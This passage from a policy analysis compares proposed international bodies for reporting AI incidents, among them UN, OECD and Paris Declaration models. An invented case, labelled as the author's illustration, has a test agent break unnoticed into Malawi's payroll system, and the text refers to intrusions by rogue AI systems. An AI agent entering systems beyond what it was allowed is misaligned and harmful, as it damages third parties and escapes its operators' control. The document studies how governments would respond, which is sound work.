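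It is unclear whether the global AI safety framework urged by UN chief Guterres would provide warnings or only lessons. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he spoke of sharing lessons from serious incidents. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, serious incidents should be reported across borders under the framework.

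Gill named three meetings in 2027 where governments could take the idea further: the AI Dialogue in May, a Swiss summit in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December, which comes after Guterres's deadline. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so his successor would have to keep pressing governments.

The summit hosts' closing declaration was a political appeal, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres has proposed a fund to help countries test AI systems, with an initial target of about $3 billion, but the declaration names no donors. Many countries would need the help. According to Head Topics, Gill said high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

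### Extending the OECD

The OECD already has definitions, reporting criteria and a monitor for AI incidents. Its Council would have to decide to let it receive confidential reports as well, and any of the 38 members could block that decision. The United States is a member, but China isn't and would need some form of associate status to take part.

A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal, uses parts of the OECD as models for a new AI body. One is its Anti-Bribery Convention, under which a technical body assesses each country and the members approve the assessment by "consensus minus one", so a country can't block its own assessment alone. For AI incidents, a similar assessment could check whether a country's reporting office passes warnings on in practice.

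The number of members affects how much this rule helps. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of objecting to an assessment, independently of the others:

| | 38 members | 193 members |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval if one objection blocks | 68% | 14% |
| Chance of approval if it takes two | 94% | 42% |

Allies often object together, as they did over accreditation at the UN, so a country with one loyal friend could still escape criticism.

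The article also cites the 2021 agreement on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, reached through the OECD, as a reason for caution, because President Trump withdrew the United States when he returned to office. Governments might not know whom to send to an AI body, according to the article. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, works because its members have similar jobs at home, but few countries have an AI ministry, and the existing ones can't investigate or punish companies.

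### What each proposal leaves open

| Proposal | Who would belong | Who would report | Who would decide | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' letter | An international body; members unspecified | Organisations that develop or test models capable of cyberattacks | Unspecified | Voting, penalties, date of publication |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | Open to all countries; 32 states and the Commission so far | Governments, to one another | UN members would design any institution | Definition of an incident, recipient, thresholds |
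| Paris Declaration | 18 leaders and 11 companies by late November | Companies and governments | Unspecified | Whether to create a mechanism at all |
| Secretary-General's framework | All UN members | Probably governments | Governments, by a procedure they have yet to choose | Whether it would carry urgent warnings |
| Extended OECD | 38 members, plus any countries they invite | Depends on the Council's decision | The Council, by mutual agreement | China's place, confidential reports |

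### The objections

The United States opposes a governing role for the UN. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council on 23 September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In February an American delegate had told the General Assembly to keep to its core missions and not "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition, according to the United Nations. The administration is less hostile to smaller groups. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, it supports cooperation among like-minded countries but complains that many such efforts have produced burdensome rules or come under Chinese influence, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’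 on AI*.

Two days after Kratsios spoke, the United States announced the incident channel with China. It therefore seems to object to international bodies that make rules, not to exchanging facts about incidents. A body that only passed on warnings would have a better chance of American support than one that also set containment standards.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Reuters on 9 October that the AI Act is sufficient to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems (reported by CNA). Less than three weeks earlier, the Commission's president had signed the Finnish-Norwegian call to explore an international institution. These positions are compatible if the Act protects Europe and something else protects other countries. The Act is a poor substitute for an international body because it gives governments outside the EU no right to receive reports.

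Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' letter. He has argued that the recent security incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI. CNA doesn't report that he opposes an international body. The letter's signatories partly agree with him about the cause, writing of "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" (quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*).

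If LeCun is right, national cybersecurity agencies might be able to prevent most of these incidents by enforcing ordinary rules, which weakens the case for a new international regulator. It weakens the case for a registry much less, because ordinary mistakes are the easiest for other companies to learn from. The victim also needs a warning, whatever caused the intrusion.

Others worry about duplication. Many members of the Security Council said the Council's work on AI should not intrude on that of other UN agencies, according to IPS Journal. The United Nations has described its AI Dialogue as complementing the work of the OECD and the G7, and the Paris signatories want to build on existing arrangements. The concern is reasonable, because a developer could have to report one intrusion to its own regulator, the European Commission, the state of California and a new international body, with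 a different form and deadline for each. Each office might also assume that another had told the victim. A new body could avoid some of this by accepting copies of national reports and taking responsibility for warning the affected country, which is nobody's job now.

### One incident under three designs (author's illustration)

The case below is invented, and none of the proposals contains the procedures described in it. A developer in London is testing an agent. At 9 am on Monday, the agent breaks into the Malawian government's payroll system in Lilongwe, and nobody there notices. The developer's monitoring detects the intrusion at 9 am on Wednesday. Staff shut the agent down and tell the British government by noon. Events up to this point are the same under all three designs.

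In **a universal forum that works by consensus**, all 193 UN members belong, keep a directory of contacts and meet once a year. A British official can write to Malawi's contact on Wednesday afternoon, and no other country can prevent this. But the official doesn't have to write, and if Britain says nothing, Malawi may never find out about the incident.

Other governments hear about the case when Britain or Malawi tells them, or at the next annual meeting. Suppose Malawi then asks the forum to publish a short account and recommend that developers test such agents offline. Britain could block the account to protect the developer. A country with no connection to the case could block the recommendation to avoid restricting its own companies. The developer could explain what happened only if no state had objected to its accreditation.

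**A small group of states and developers.** The group's members are 18 governments and 11 companies, as in Paris. Britain and the developer are among them, but Malawi isn't. The developer sends an alert over the group's confidential channel at noon on Wednesday, and by evening the other ten companies are searching their own records for similar behaviour.

Malawi isn't on the channel, so it depends on the group's rules for a warning. If the rules make the developer's government responsible for warning outsiders, Malawi hears that afternoon. If members must first agree to release the information, one objection could delay the warning, and 29 governments and companies could know about a security flaw in Malawi's payroll system before Malawi does. If companies have an equal say, the objection could come from the developer itself.

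Under a **technical secretariat with delegated authority**, member states agree when they join that developers must report any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into a foreign system to a duty desk, and that the duty officer may warn the affected government without anyone's approval. If Britain and Malawi were both members and the developer reported at noon on Wednesday, Malawi would hear within an hour.

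Once Malawi has repaired the system, the secretariat sends all members a technical warning without names. After 90 days it publishes an account, with comments from Malawi and the developer. Member states can change the rules or dismiss the head of the secretariat at their annual meeting, but no single state can stop a warning or a publication.

| | Universal forum | Small group | Secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|
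| Malawi learns | Wednesday afternoon, if Britain chooses to write | Wednesday afternoon, later or never, depending on the rule for outsiders | By 1 pm on Wednesday |
| Other developers learn | When somebody publishes the case | Wednesday | After the repair |
| Other governments learn | Possibly at the next annual meeting | Members on Wednesday, others later or never | After the repair |
| The public learns | If Britain, Malawi or the developer publishes, or all states agree | If the developer or the group publishes | After 90 days |
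| One objection can stop | Accreditation, a joint account, a recommendation | A warning to outsiders, if the group must approve it | The founding agreement |

The secretariat does best partly because the example assumes that governments have already given it these powers. They might never do so, and even with these powers it couldn't force the developer to hand over its records. A universal forum could warn Malawi almost as quickly if its members accepted a duty to notify. The small group is better than the other two at alerting developers, who could be running agents with the same problem.

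The results change if the developer is American. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft joined the Paris group although the United States didn't, so they could send an alert without the US government taking part. A secretariat created by a treaty the United States had rejected could only ask them to report voluntarily. But the US government can also interfere with voluntary cooperation. Until 11 October, the Trump administration blocked American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing, according to CNA.

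A fast warning is also useful only if somebody in Lilongwe can act on it. The official who receives it may need help to take the payroll system offline without stopping wages. A secretariat could keep engineers on call for this, though member governments would have to pay for them. In the other two designs, Malawi would have to ask another government or the developer for help.

None of the designs settles who pays for the damage. At the November summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, answered a similar question about an agent that hacks a Barbadian bank. She said the AI laboratory should pay, and that her government should be able to switch off a model it had bought. An off switch for customers wouldn't have helped Malawi, which never bought the agent. The Paris signatories recognise a need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, but a modest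 repair bill in Lilongwe might not count as large-scale.

### The trade-offs

A universal body takes longer to reach agreement, but a small one leaves out many possible victims. In the Malawi case, one official can send a warning to another in minutes, and the delay comes from collective decisions. Governments could therefore keep a universal list of contacts and let a smaller group work out forms and technical methods. Wong's pilot could begin this way. The first members might choose definitions that suit them, though, and countries that joined later would have to accept those definitions. Gill points out that AI risks arise wherever people deploy systems without safeguards, as well as at the most advanced laboratories. That is a good reason to include from the start some countries where this happens.

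Confidential reports may be franker, but the public cannot check them. One system could combine the Paris group's private exchanges with the scientists' eventual publication by making reports public after a fixed period. In the meantime, the body could publish how many reports it had received, how quickly it had warned the victims and how many companies had filed nothing. Those figures would help outsiders judge whether the body was doing its job and would reveal little to an attacker.

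If rival powers adopt the founding rules by consensus, each can demand limits on what the secretariat may do without permission. Governments have more reason to refuse a more powerful secretariat. A duty officer who forwards facts to an affected country threatens national control much less than one who can order a developer to disconnect its machines. The scientists' plan puts the registry and the containment standards in the same body, so opposition to the standards could also delay the registry. Governments could avoid this by adopting the registry and the power to send warnings first, and negotiating the standards separately.
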